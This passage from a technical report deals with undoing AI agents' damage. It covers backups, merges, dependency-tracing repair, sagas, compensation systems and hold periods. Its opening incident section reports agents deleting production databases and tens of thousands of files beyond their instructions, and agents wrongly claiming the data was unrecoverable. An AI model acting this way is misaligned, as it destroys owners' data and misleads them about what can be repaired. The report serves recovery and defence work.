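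Baude had recovered all his files from Dropbox by 6 November. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Dropbox keeps earlier versions of the files it stores, and the agent had no way to alter them. An ordinary synchronised folder might not have helped, since it copies deletions as well as edits. Cross also notes that Baude has not disclosed which Claude model he used or how it accessed his files, so we can't tell whether the model or the permissions he gave it were mainly at fault.

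### Where the surviving copies were

Lemkin, Crane and Baude all recovered their data from copies kept by another company. Crane's case shows why the agent shouldn't be able to reach the copy: PocketOS had backups, but one request removed both the database and the customer's access to the backups. *The Challenge* also had a backup, but it didn't work. A deployer therefore has to test a restore before an incident to know what it could recover.

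The agents misjudged what could be recovered. Replit's agent said restoration was impossible, and the PocketOS agent, when Crane asked for an explanation, described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Both databases were recovered. An agent can see only what its tools and credentials allow, and only Railway could see the disaster backups, so Crane reasonably concluded that three months of data were gone. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was irreversible for the agent and hard to recover for Crane, who had to depend on Railway.

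These incidents also show that the number of actions an agent took can be a poor guide to how much repair work is needed. At PocketOS, one agent took one damaging action in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, and caused a weekend of emergency work for every rental firm that relied on the database. In an unverified account from September 2026, which Cross also describes, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another apparently led it to the originals. It reportedly also wiped the project's local version history, which a programmer would normally use to recover the files.

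### Why the cases give no rate of loss

The table doesn't show that owners usually get their data back, because it includes only cases that people thought worth publicising, and there is no count of the agents that ran without trouble over the same period. 李 (2026) likewise writes in *大模型安全拉响警报* that a few users' complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol can't establish that the model was the only cause of the deletions, or how common such deletions are.

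It isn't clear which way public reports of these incidents are skewed. Dramatic losses get more attention than small ones, and a programmer who restores a lost file within a minute has little reason to post about it, which makes agents look more destructive than they are. But a company that has permanently lost its customers' records has a reason to keep quiet, which makes agents look less destructive.

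Early reports can also be wrong about the outcome. Crane published his post when he believed the data was gone, and *Aftonbladet*'s story about a rogue agent spread abroad within a day. Anyone compiling a list of incidents from the first headlines would have wrongly recorded the PocketOS loss as permanent and the television series incident as caused by an agent.

The sample also covers only deleted or emptied files and databases, where one surviving copy can solve the whole problem. It includes no mistaken payments, leaked documents or bad contracts, which a backup would do little to fix.

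### Repair after a model rollback

None of these owners recovered anything through a model rollback. There is also no known case of a developer rolling back a model and then systematically undoing what its agents had done. A company could have done this privately, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that it has never happened. OpenAI has at least reviewed past agent actions, as the section on audit logs describes.

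GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a natural candidate for a rollback. According to Ticong, OpenAI's own tests had found it slightly worse than the earlier GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone. But the deleted files had been on users' own computers and servers, so although OpenAI could change its software for everyone at once, each user had to find their own backup.

A deployer can more easily do this kind of repair in bulk because it controls its own systems and can copy them in advance. According to IT Brew, the data security company Rubrik released a tool in August 2025 that makes such copies and can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code.

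## How can files, databases and deployed code be restored without losing later work?

A surviving backup lets the owner restore old data, but it contains nothing written since it was made. If the invented company returns its database to the hour before the faulty model went live, it removes its agents' 2,160 record edits but also loses six hours of orders, payments and address changes. The company needs more than a backup to remove the agents' changes and keep everyone else's.

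### What has to exist beforehand

A snapshot is a copy of a disk, folder or database as it stood at one moment. Copying everything each time would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write, which freezes the existing data and puts every later change in a new layer on top. To go back, the system discards that layer.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that one step by a coding agent changed, on average, about 0.005% of the file data in its sandbox and 12.2% of its memory. The paper's system saves only those changes. It takes a snapshot in 10.83 milliseconds and returns to one in 1.86 milliseconds on average, while two existing sandbox systems needed about a second to take one and half a second to return. The faster return matters little to a company repairing damage hours later, but the faster snapshots make it practical to take one before every action. This protects work done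 before a mistake but not work done afterwards.

Version history keeps earlier versions of each file, so the owner can restore one file and leave the rest alone, as the law professor did with Dropbox. Programmers mostly use Git, which groups changes to one or more files into a commit and records which commit came before it. Git can only restore work that someone has committed.

Before a database changes a row, it records the old value in an undo log. It groups changes into transactions, each of which it carries out either completely or not at all. If a transaction fails halfway, the database uses the log to restore the old values. Once a transaction commits, its changes are permanent and the ordinary rollback command can no longer undo them. Waghmare and Sufi encountered this problem with a tool that edits rows in SQLite, a small database program. The tool commits before it returns its answer,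 so when they issued a rollback afterwards, no transaction was open.

After a commit, the usual remedy is point-in-time recovery:

1. Load the last full backup from before the fault.
2. Replay the log of every change since that backup, in order.
3. Stop just before the faulty transaction committed.

Restoring a database to a moment before a fault requires a backup made before the fault and an unbroken log of changes since that backup. In a patent application filed for Oracle in 2003, Lee, Loaiza and colleagues describe a variant of this method that combines undo and redo records to return a database to a moment before the faulty commit.

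All these methods fail if the system has already deleted the data they need. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints of a project's files and skips any file over 10 MB. At the invented company's rate of 15 changes an hour, an agent would reach 20 checkpoints in 80 minutes if each change triggered one, but the company noticed its fault only after five hours. The coding agent Cline sets no such limit by default.

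### When someone has edited the file since

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores a saved copy of the whole file. The second does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the versions from before the agent's edit and just after it with the current one. It removes the agent's changes and keeps any made later. If the agent and a later editor changed the same line, the program can't determine which text to keep, so it leaves the file for a person to sort out.

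They ran each method on four small files, which differed only in their character sets and line endings. All four files gave the same result every time:

| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
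| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

In a fourth scenario, the software failed to save a copy before the edit, and it withheld the edit in all 12 runs. All 48 runs together show how the methods behave, but they can't show how often the same results would occur with real documents. The runs also didn't include later edits that arrived during a restoration. This could happen on a busy shared file, where someone might change the file just after the software checks that nobody has.

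A merge only compares text. Suppose an agent changes a delivery time from 3 days to 30 in one paragraph, and a colleague then adds another paragraph advising customers to order a month ahead. Using a merge to undo the agent's change would restore the 3 days and keep the advice, without warning that they are now inconsistent.

### Undo commands in Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also tried six Git and SQLite tools in 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the text. In Git they used a soft reset to move the project back by one commit while leaving the files on disk unchanged. After an ordinary commit by an agent, this restored everything they measured. But if a colleague had committed since, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the project's main line and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work wasn't lost. Checking that the newest commit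 was still the agent's prevented the mistaken removal by leaving the decision to a person when it wasn't. Git's revert command suits this case better, because the user names the commit to undo and Git adds a new commit with the opposite changes.

Waghmare and Sufi rated the commit tool as restorable in their draft, but they found that this holds only when no merge is pending. When a programmer is partway through merging two lines of work, Git keeps a few small files that record what it is joining. If an agent commits at that moment, a soft reset brings back the project's files and its previous commit but not those records. The next commit would then look like an ordinary one, with no sign of the merge.

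In SQLite, deleting a newly created table undid its creation as long as nobody had used the table. When someone had added a row, the deletion destroyed that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that would have passed. With SQLite's automatic numbering switched on, deleting the table also left behind an empty internal table, which does no obvious harm but means the restoration wasn't exact.

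Edits to existing rows were undone more successfully, provided that someone had saved the old values. The undo command included a condition, such as "set the price back to $40 only if it is still $4". It restored the right value when nobody else had changed anything and when someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the condition matched no rows, so the newer value stayed.

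The invented company could run a command like this over all 2,160 record edits its agents made. The command would automatically restore the records that nobody had changed since and give staff a list of the rest. This is probably the best method for edits that no later work depends on, because it takes little effort and staff can see where it fails.

### Unsaved drafts in a browser

Some work has no earlier version anywhere. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms in three browsers, then closed the tab. Reopening it recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor, which allows formatting such as bold type and bullet points. If the page had saved every keystroke to the computer's local storage, the full text came back in every browser, even when they opened the address again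 instead of reopening the closed tab.

In Chromium and Firefox, they also restarted the whole browser. Locally saved text survived if they kept the same user profile, but nothing survived in a new one. They tested Safari by hand on a desktop and the other two through automation without a visible window, so the difference may not come from the browsers. The web page's design matters more to a deployer, because whether an agent's closed tab can be undone depends on how the page's programmer built it.

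### Tracing what others built on the mistake

Conditional undo protects a record that someone has changed since. It can't find records that someone has calculated from the wrong value.

Take five records in the company's shop database. At 10:00 an agent wrongly changes the supplier's price for a lamp from $20 to $2. At 10:30 a manager brings in a new pricing rule, and a program sets the shop price to twice the supplier's price. At 11:00 another program sets the members' price to 10% below the shop price. At 11:15 a clerk enters a customer's new address. Nobody touches the price of a chair. The company now has four ways to go about the repair:

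| Record | At 9:00 | Now | Restore the 9:00 snapshot | Undo only the agent's edit | Also undo the edits that depend on it | Also re-run those edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's price | $20 | $2 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Shop price | $45 | $4 | $45 | $4 | $45 | $40 |
| Members' price | $42 | $3.60 | $42 | $3.60 | $42 | $36 |
| Customer's address | Old | New | Old | New | New | New |
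| Chair price | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Restoring the snapshot loses the new address. Undoing only the agent's edit leaves the lamp on sale for $4. Undoing the two dependent edits as well removes the bad prices but also the manager's new rule. Only re-running those two edits produces the prices the shop would have had without the agent's mistake.

Database researchers worked on finding dependent edits long before AI agents. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu published a method in 2002, with malicious attackers in mind. In *ODAM*, Luenam and Liu built a version for a commercial database that makes repairs while the database is in use. The search starts from the bad transaction and marks every later transaction that read a value it wrote. It then marks every transaction that read a value from one of those, and so on until it finds no more. In the example, it marks the shop price, because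 the pricing program read the supplier's price, and then the members' price. It does not mark the address. The repair undoes the marked transactions and keeps the others.

If someone has since entered the correct supplier's price without looking at the wrong one, the record is already right, and restoring the old value would introduce an error.

The method requires a record of what each transaction read, but an ordinary undo log records only what the transaction wrote. It also can't detect influence that passes through people. If a buyer sees the $4 price on her screen and cancels an order for more lamps, no record links the cancellation to the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, recommends that anyone who claims to have repaired such damage list which dependent items they repaired and tested, which they couldn't reach, and what remains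 uncertain. That seems right for databases too, since a repair can cover only the dependencies someone found.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Re-running later work requires a record of what people were trying to do. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built such a record into an email server. If an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly and loses mail for hours before noticing, the system can rewind the whole server, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake. The administrator then fixes the filter or makes any other repair she likes. Finally, the system replays everything the users did in the meantime, and the corrected filter handles the mail properly.

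The rewind copies back all the stored data, so the system doesn't have to identify what went wrong or which data was damaged. For the replay, the log holds requests, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", and the repaired server carries them out again. Copying back the data from later in the day would bring back the damage too.

Replay can change what users have already seen. For example, a message someone read in the morning may disappear because the corrected filter blocks it. Brown and Patterson's system detects these inconsistencies and compensates for them in a way suited to the application. It ignores changes to anything nobody had looked at, because the repair is meant to make such changes.

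The invented company could use the model rollback as the repair step. It would restore the records, switch to the older model and give that model the customers' original requests again. But a language model may respond differently when given the same request twice, which a mail server normally would not. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent restored to a checkpoint produces slightly different requests on the second run, which outside services treat as new ones. The company would therefore have to block the agent's payments and emails during the replay.

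Replaying everything is also wasteful when most of the later work had nothing to do with the mistake. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) addresses this with Retro, a system for repairing a computer after a break-in. Retro continuously records which programs read and wrote which files. Once the administrator has identified the attacker's first action, Retro rolls back the files that action changed and omits the action from the replay. It then re-runs the later actions whose inputs are now different, and repeats this for whatever those actions affected.

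Retro preserves later work by checking whether a repair changes the specific data that each later action used. Suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file, and a user, Alice, then logs in. Her login read the altered file, so a simple search for dependencies would mark the login as affected. Retro leaves it alone if Alice's own entry is the same before and after the repair. Kim and colleagues report that Taser, an earlier system that followed every dependency, wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files.

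Retro recovered from all ten attacks it was tested on. Six recoveries needed no help from the user. In two, the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two the user had to redo some work by hand. But recording made a website for submitting conference papers run 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day. The most demanding workloads ran up to 127% slower and produced up to 150 GB a day. At 4 GB a day, a 2 TB disk holds more than a year of history. Giving Retro its own processor core removed the slowdown on the conference site.

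Retro works on one machine, and only if someone finds the fault before Retro deletes the relevant logs. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) extends the approach to separate web services that exchange data. Its system, Aire, passes repairs from one service to the next, even if some are offline at the time. Aire recovered from four realistic attacks. On a question-and-answer site, it added 19–30% to processor time and stored 6–9 KB per request, so a million requests would take less than 10 GB. But Chandra and colleagues had to adapt each application to Aire first. The company could do this for its own stock and pricing systems, and perhaps persuade a close supplier to do the same, but its bank is unlikely to let a customer's software rewrite the bank's records.

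Repair time depends mainly on how far the damage has spread. *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), a doctoral thesis that covers Aire and two related systems, reports that recovery took a fraction of the original running time when an attack had affected only a few requests. Kim and colleagues warn that if a fault has wide effects and is left unrepaired for a long time, Retro would have to re-run much of the system and leave the user many conflicts to resolve. Forty agents making mistakes for six hours seem closer to that case. A deployer with limited time might trace the dependencies of its most important records, such as prices and stock levels, and use conditional undo for the rest.

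### How far the newer agent systems reach

Developers have recently built undo functions for agents. These are still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works and counts only 27 with any rollback mechanism. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and sorted them by what they restore. Some restore only the agent's own state, such as its conversation and its progress through a task. Others also restore the files in its workspace, and a few restore a whole virtual machine, including its running programs.

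*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose an earlier checkpoint to return to when it judges that it is stuck. The system then restores the agent's conversation and workspace files together, and gives it notes on what it tried so that it doesn't repeat the failed attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, two OpenAI models succeeded more often this way than by carrying on, by starting again with notes, or by having another model review each action for safety.

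AgentRewind covers only the workspace folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. DeltaBox restores running programs as well as files, but Dong and colleagues write that it "undoes nothing remotely", and that undoing a write to a remote database requires help from the service that runs the database.

*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves an agent's conversation, tool calls, settings and intermediate reasoning, and lets users branch off from any saved point. The project's software page, *Agent Git* (2025), also advertises "Tool Reversal", which it describes as undoing the side effects of tools, including database writes and calls to other services. A call to another service can be undone only as far as that service allows. The paper's experiment measured how much repeated work a rollback saves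 when developers compare prompts, and did not test Tool Reversal.

Even inside the sandbox, AgentRewind and DeltaBox don't preserve later work. Both return files wholesale to a saved state, much like the whole-file copies that erased every later edit in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. This works for an agent working alone for an hour, which is their intended use, but it works poorly for a shared folder.

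Branching avoids the problem until the agent's changes are merged. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), an agent works in a private copy-on-write version of the files, and its changes reach the originals only if a person or an automated check, such as a set of tests, accepts them. Creating a private version takes less than 350 millionths of a second. *GitLake* (2026) offers the same for the large tables that companies use for data analysis, and a person can review the agent's changes before merging them. The company behind it, Bauplan, has run millions of jobs on hundreds of thousands of such branches.

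As long as a change stays in its branch, nobody else can build on it, so the owner can discard it without losing anyone's later work. But a reviewer who trusts a faulty model may well merge its mistakes, and then the company has to trace what depends on them.

### Why reverting code is only the first step

Restoring the old version of deployed code is usually the easy part. Engineers revert the commit or redeploy the previous version, and the program behaves as it did before. This can fail if other code has come to rely on the change. When a team deploys 20 times an hour, a colleague may already have written a feature that uses a function from the bad commit. If the two changes touch different lines, Git reverts the commit without reporting a conflict, and the program then breaks. The engineers therefore need to test the combined code before deploying it.

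Data migrations, which change how a database is organised to fit a new version of the code, cause more trouble. Suppose an agent combines customers' home and mobile numbers into a single "phone" column, keeps the mobile number where there is one, and deletes the two old columns. Reverting the code brings back a program that looks for two columns that no longer exist. A reverse migration can recreate the columns, but the company needs a snapshot from before the migration to recover the home numbers the agent discarded. Customers who signed up after the migration gave only one number, and the database doesn't record whether it is a home or mobile number.

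*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that teams keep the earlier configuration, the tool versions it worked with and the steps for reversing any migration, and that they test the whole procedure before relying on it. The paper is about agents that update their own software and memory, but the advice applies to any deployment. Many engineers also split a risky migration in two. They first add the new columns while keeping the old ones up to date, then delete the old ones weeks later, when they are sure they won't need to go back.

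Reverting the code also leaves in place the records that the faulty version wrote, such as three hours of orders from a checkout page that left off the delivery charge. Brown and Patterson describe the same problem with an upgrade that corrupts data, where restoring a backup loses everything that arrived after it was made. Engineers can instead find the orders that the faulty version handled and recalculate them with the correct code, which is a small, manual form of selective re-execution. They have to replace the faulty code first, or it will keep writing bad records while they work. Recalculating an order doesn't collect the missing charge, so the company still has to decide whether to ask the customer for it.

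Software packages, which other programmers download and build into their own products, are the hardest to get back. If an agent publishes a faulty one, the company can withdraw it from the public registry, which stops new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies. Some of those copies will be in products the company doesn't know about. The company can publish a warning and a corrected version, but then has to wait for other people to install it.

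## How do agent systems delay or compensate for actions they cannot restore?

Backups and logs can repair only data that the company controls. If an agent has booked a hotel room, the booking is in the hotel's database, which the company can't restore. It can cancel the room, but that is a new action with its own rules and fees. It can also set up its agents to hold a booking until someone has had a chance to stop it. Developers of agent systems have tried both approaches, and most of the ideas come from databases.

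### Sagas

A database often locks the records a transaction uses so that nobody else can change them until it finishes. That works for a bank transfer lasting a few milliseconds, but a task lasting hours would keep everyone else waiting. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such long tasks. A saga splits the task into short steps that each commit separately, and pairs every step with a compensating step that offsets its effects. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed ones, starting with the latest.

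In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ to C₁. A task that fails at its fourth step therefore runs T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. The order matters because a later step may need something an earlier one created. If an agent opens an account with a supplier and then places an order through it, it has to cancel the order before it closes the account.

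Because a saga doesn't lock anything for the whole task, outsiders can see and react to the half-finished work. While an agent has the last room in a hotel booked, the hotel turns other guests away, and cancelling the booking later doesn't bring them back.

### A trip that fails at the last booking

Chang and Geng's example is a traveller from San Francisco who wants to visit Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. The agent makes five bookings in order: the flight to Berlin, the Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. Suppose the first four succeed, at a total cost of $1,880, and then the agent can't find a flight home within the budget. (The prices and outcomes here are invented.) The system works backwards:

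| Compensating step | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| C₄: cancel the Cologne hotel ($300) | Full refund | Nothing |
| C₃: cancel the train ($80) | The railway's system doesn't respond | An $80 ticket |
| C₂: cancel the Berlin hotel ($600) | Refund, less one night | A $150 charge |
| C₁: cancel the flight to Berlin ($900) | Refund, less a fee | A $100 charge |

The traveller gets $1,550 back, but she has lost $250 in fees and still has a train ticket she doesn't want. The agent had also emailed her host in Berlin with her arrival time, and it can only correct that by sending another email.

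When a compensation fails, as with the train, the system can retry the cancellation if repeating it does no harm. It can also go on to cancel the hotel and the flight, since those cancellations don't depend on the train. If the railway's system stays down, a person has to phone the railway.

It helps if the system reports these leftovers instead of just saying it has undone the task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) labels each effect of an abandoned task. An effect is "clean" if its compensation worked, "leaked" if it was irreversible and had already gone out, and "unresolved" if the compensation failed or left a cost. In the example, only the Cologne hotel is clean. The email has leaked, and the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight are unresolved.

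### Compensation in agent systems

A programmer writes the steps of a traditional saga in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows beforehand which compensations the task will need. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this by logging every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, RAC compensates for everything in the log, latest first.

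RAC can take a compensating action from the developer's settings or from the tool's own description, which might list "cancel_flight" as the opposite of "book_flight". Otherwise, it asks a language model to find one.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on tasks whose instructions didn't mention what might go wrong. They compared it with a plain agent, the same agent with added instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and had three attempts at each task:

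| What goes wrong | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is the best test of compensation because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three times, so it succeeded in two of six attempts overall. They attribute the worse results to hallucination, where the model makes things up. There were too few attempts to show which system is better, but the results suggest that a more capable model doesn't make compensation reliable.

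RAC also did well on a larger set of customer service tasks. RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded on 97% of the airline tasks, compared with 82% for the plain agent. The benchmark counts declining a task and leaving nothing behind as a success, so the figures partly measure caution.

Relying on RAC carries two risks. First, if it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. That is reasonable for a command that prints text on a screen, but not for a tool that sends email, which may also lack a compensation. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. Second, in their pseudocode, the procedure stops and reports an error as soon as one compensation fails. On the trip to Germany, it would stop at the train and leave the Berlin hotel and the flight booked.

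SagaLLM prepares more in advance. A language model drafts a plan, the user approves it, and the system turns it into a saga. The system records, outside the model, what it has done and which steps depend on which, so it can compensate for only the affected steps. Separate agents check the plan against its constraints.

Chang and Geng use the travel booking only to illustrate the design. Their experiments used four scheduling problems, such as getting friends to a wedding on time, and they describe individual cases without giving success rates. In one case, a traffic alert arrived at 1 pm, and DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport just after 1 pm, although under the original plan he had already been there at 12:40. A model that planned a repair this way could leave out a payment it had already made, which is why the record has to be outside the model.

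Perera and colleagues found that SagaLLM could also compensate far too much. In one run without the usual limits, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but a real cancellation may incur a fee or send someone a notification. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code didn't run and the researchers had to repair it.

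STRATUS uses compensation for a narrower job, fixing faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third tries to fix it. According to Kang and colleagues, an undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and the system scores how serious the fault is. If an attempted fix fails, the undo agent returns the service to its state before the attempt. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the undo agent contributed.

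STRATUS works on cloud services, whose health is fairly easy to measure. If a fix makes things worse, error rates rise within minutes. A company that pays the wrong supplier gets no such signal, and may first learn of the mistake when the supplier it should have paid writes to ask for the money.

Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified compensation system, modelled on SagaLLM, alongside their own POLAR. It raised the average task score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and service and lowered it in 11, so adding compensation evidently doesn't always help an agent do its job. They caution that their version is an adaptation of SagaLLM, not a faithful copy. The scores measure how well agents completed tasks, not how much damage they left behind.

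### How far back to go

RAC undoes everything in its log, even if only the last step was wrong. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule that undoes less when a user changes her mind during a task. The agent finds the earliest action that is hard to undo and conflicts with her new wishes. It goes back to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything done since that point, and replans the rest.

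If the agent goes back less far than the earliest-conflict rule requires, a conflicting action stays in place, while going back further discards good work and may leave more to compensate for. The rule therefore removes the conflict with the least lost work and compensation, provided that going further back never reduces that total and that only hard-to-undo actions can conflict with the new request.

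Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a benchmark they built with simulated tools. Its three tasks are planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was the agent, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the user's change | Quality | Completed steps wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 |
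| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on with the new instructions, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The difference in quality between the rule and a full restart is small enough to be chance, but the restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The rule didn't save computing, though, because it used about 137,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run, compared with 117,000 for a restart.

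The 14.6-fold saving depends heavily on how the test was set up. The user's change always arrived right after the agent's first hard-to-undo action and contradicted it. Under the rule, the agent therefore rarely had to undo more than one step, while a restart also discarded all its preparation. The quality result was weaker with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 2.07 with the rule, 2.48 with a restart and 2.08 when it ignored the change.

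Zhai and colleagues also varied when the change arrived, using a simple program in place of a language model. When the change came after all the hard-to-undo actions, every method scored between 2.89 and 3.11, so how the agent responded made little difference.

### When the fault appears after the task

RAC, SagaLLM and STRATUS mostly respond to problems they detect during a task, such as a failed booking or a mistake found by a check. But a faulty model can pay the wrong supplier without causing any error. The payment company reports success, the task ends, and nothing triggers compensation. The company that rolls back the model may discover the fault hours later.

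A company often has fewer ways to compensate by the time it rolls back a model. A hotel's free cancellation period may have ended, and the harness may have deleted the record of which booking belonged to which task. To compensate later, the company has to keep the log, the booking references and the list of compensations after each task finishes. RAC's log is designed to last, so the company could in principle run the compensations the next day. But Perera and colleagues didn't test this, and RAC would compensate for every action in the log, including the correct ones.

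The invented company should also apply the earliest-conflict rule to each task separately. If it applied the rule to all 3,600 actions as a single sequence, one bad action in the first few minutes would make it undo almost everything that followed. It should let the restored model, or a person, choose any compensations that aren't already on the list, because the faulty model might choose those badly as well.

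### Delaying the action

An action that hasn't taken effect needs no compensation. Software offers several ways to put a gap between an agent's decision and its effect:

| Method | What happens at once | What makes it final |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes a message | A person sends it |
| Soft deletion | The system hides the item but keeps it | A set time passes |
| Staged change | The agent changes a private copy | A person or an automated check approves it |
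| Hold period | The action joins a queue | A set time passes and nobody cancels it |

A delay works only if it applies to every route the agent can use. Railway's 48-hour delay didn't protect PocketOS, because it covered only deletions made on the website.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to a whole task. The agent changes files in a private copy, while its messages and other outgoing requests wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the changes and outgoing requests together. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and sends the requests; otherwise it discards them all.

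Checking a whole task can reveal problems that checking each step alone would miss. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they may leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results each new result came from, so it can trace the message back to the key and block the message. In another example, a cleanup command stays within its permitted folder but would delete a suspiciously large number of files, so Cordon cancels the deletion.

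Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed five only afterwards. The comparison favours Cordon because the team designed the tasks around the kinds of risk it checks for. Tasks finished about a quarter faster with Cordon, excluding time spent waiting for approval.

Atomix decides what to delay according to the type of action. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix lets it reserve the flight and hotel immediately, because Atomix can cancel them. It holds back the confirmation email and returns a reply that the email is queued. Atomix sends the email only when the booking is complete and no earlier work that could affect it is still running.

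Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with tasks that should have ended without sending an email, because a tool failed, for example, or the information was out of date. Each method had 500 chances to send an email by mistake:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classified | 300 |

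All the methods also sent the 500 emails they should have sent. The saga did badly because it acts only after the email has gone. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. Two other methods also avoided sending emails by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool. One of them, Try-Confirm-Cancel, asks a service to reserve something and then confirm or cancel it, so it works only if the service supports these steps.

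Neither Atomix nor Cordon can guarantee that a group of outside actions will either all happen or not happen at all. If a task ends with two emails and the second fails, the first has already been sent. Atomix records which actions went out and which didn't, and leaves a person to deal with the result.

A faulty model can also get a harmful action past both systems if it has permission and causes no technical error. For example, it might pay a real supplier the wrong amount. Cordon's rules mostly cover secrets, untrusted information and permissions, and Atomix leaves developers to add any check on whether an action makes sense, so the payment would probably go out as soon as the task ended.

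### How much a hold period saves

A hold period can catch such mistakes because the action is still pending after the task ends. The invented company's agents made 60 payments an hour for six hours before the model rollback, or 360 in total. If each payment had been held for four hours, the 240 from the last four hours would still have been in the queue at the rollback. The 120 from the first two hours would already have gone out.

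As long as the hold is no longer than the exposure window, the calculation is:

**payments gone = payments per hour × (exposure window − hold period)**

If the hold is longer than the window, no payments have left the queue. Once a payment has left, the payment system's rules determine whether anyone can still cancel it.

The company can do better by stopping the queue as soon as it discovers the fault, without waiting for the rollback. It made the discovery after five hours. With a four-hour hold, only the first hour's 60 payments had left by then:

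| Hold period | Gone if the queue runs until the rollback | Gone if the company stops it on discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 300 |
| 1 hour | 300 | 240 |
| 2 hours | 240 | 180 |
| 4 hours | 120 | 60 |
| 5 hours | 60 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 0 | 0 |

The hold catches everything only if it lasts at least as long as the company takes to notice a fault. Five hours is enough here, but OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem with its GPT-4o update. Detecting faults faster therefore helps as much as a longer hold, and it doesn't delay anyone's payment.

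The figures assume that the agents spread their payments evenly. If they paid all 360 invoices in the first hour, a four-hour hold would stop none of them. The company also has to check the queued payments, since most of them may be correct. If it cancels all 240, it will have to resubmit the correct ones, and some suppliers will get their money late.

A hold on an action should also delay everything that depends on it. If a payment waits four hours but the email announcing it goes out immediately, cancelling the payment makes the email false. Atomix groups actions that belong together, which would help, but it releases them when the task is complete rather than after a set time.

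### What waiting costs

A hold period delays every correct action to catch a few wrong ones. If a company makes 60 payments an hour and holds each for four hours, it always has about 240 payments waiting. At an average of $500 each, its suppliers are waiting for about $120,000.

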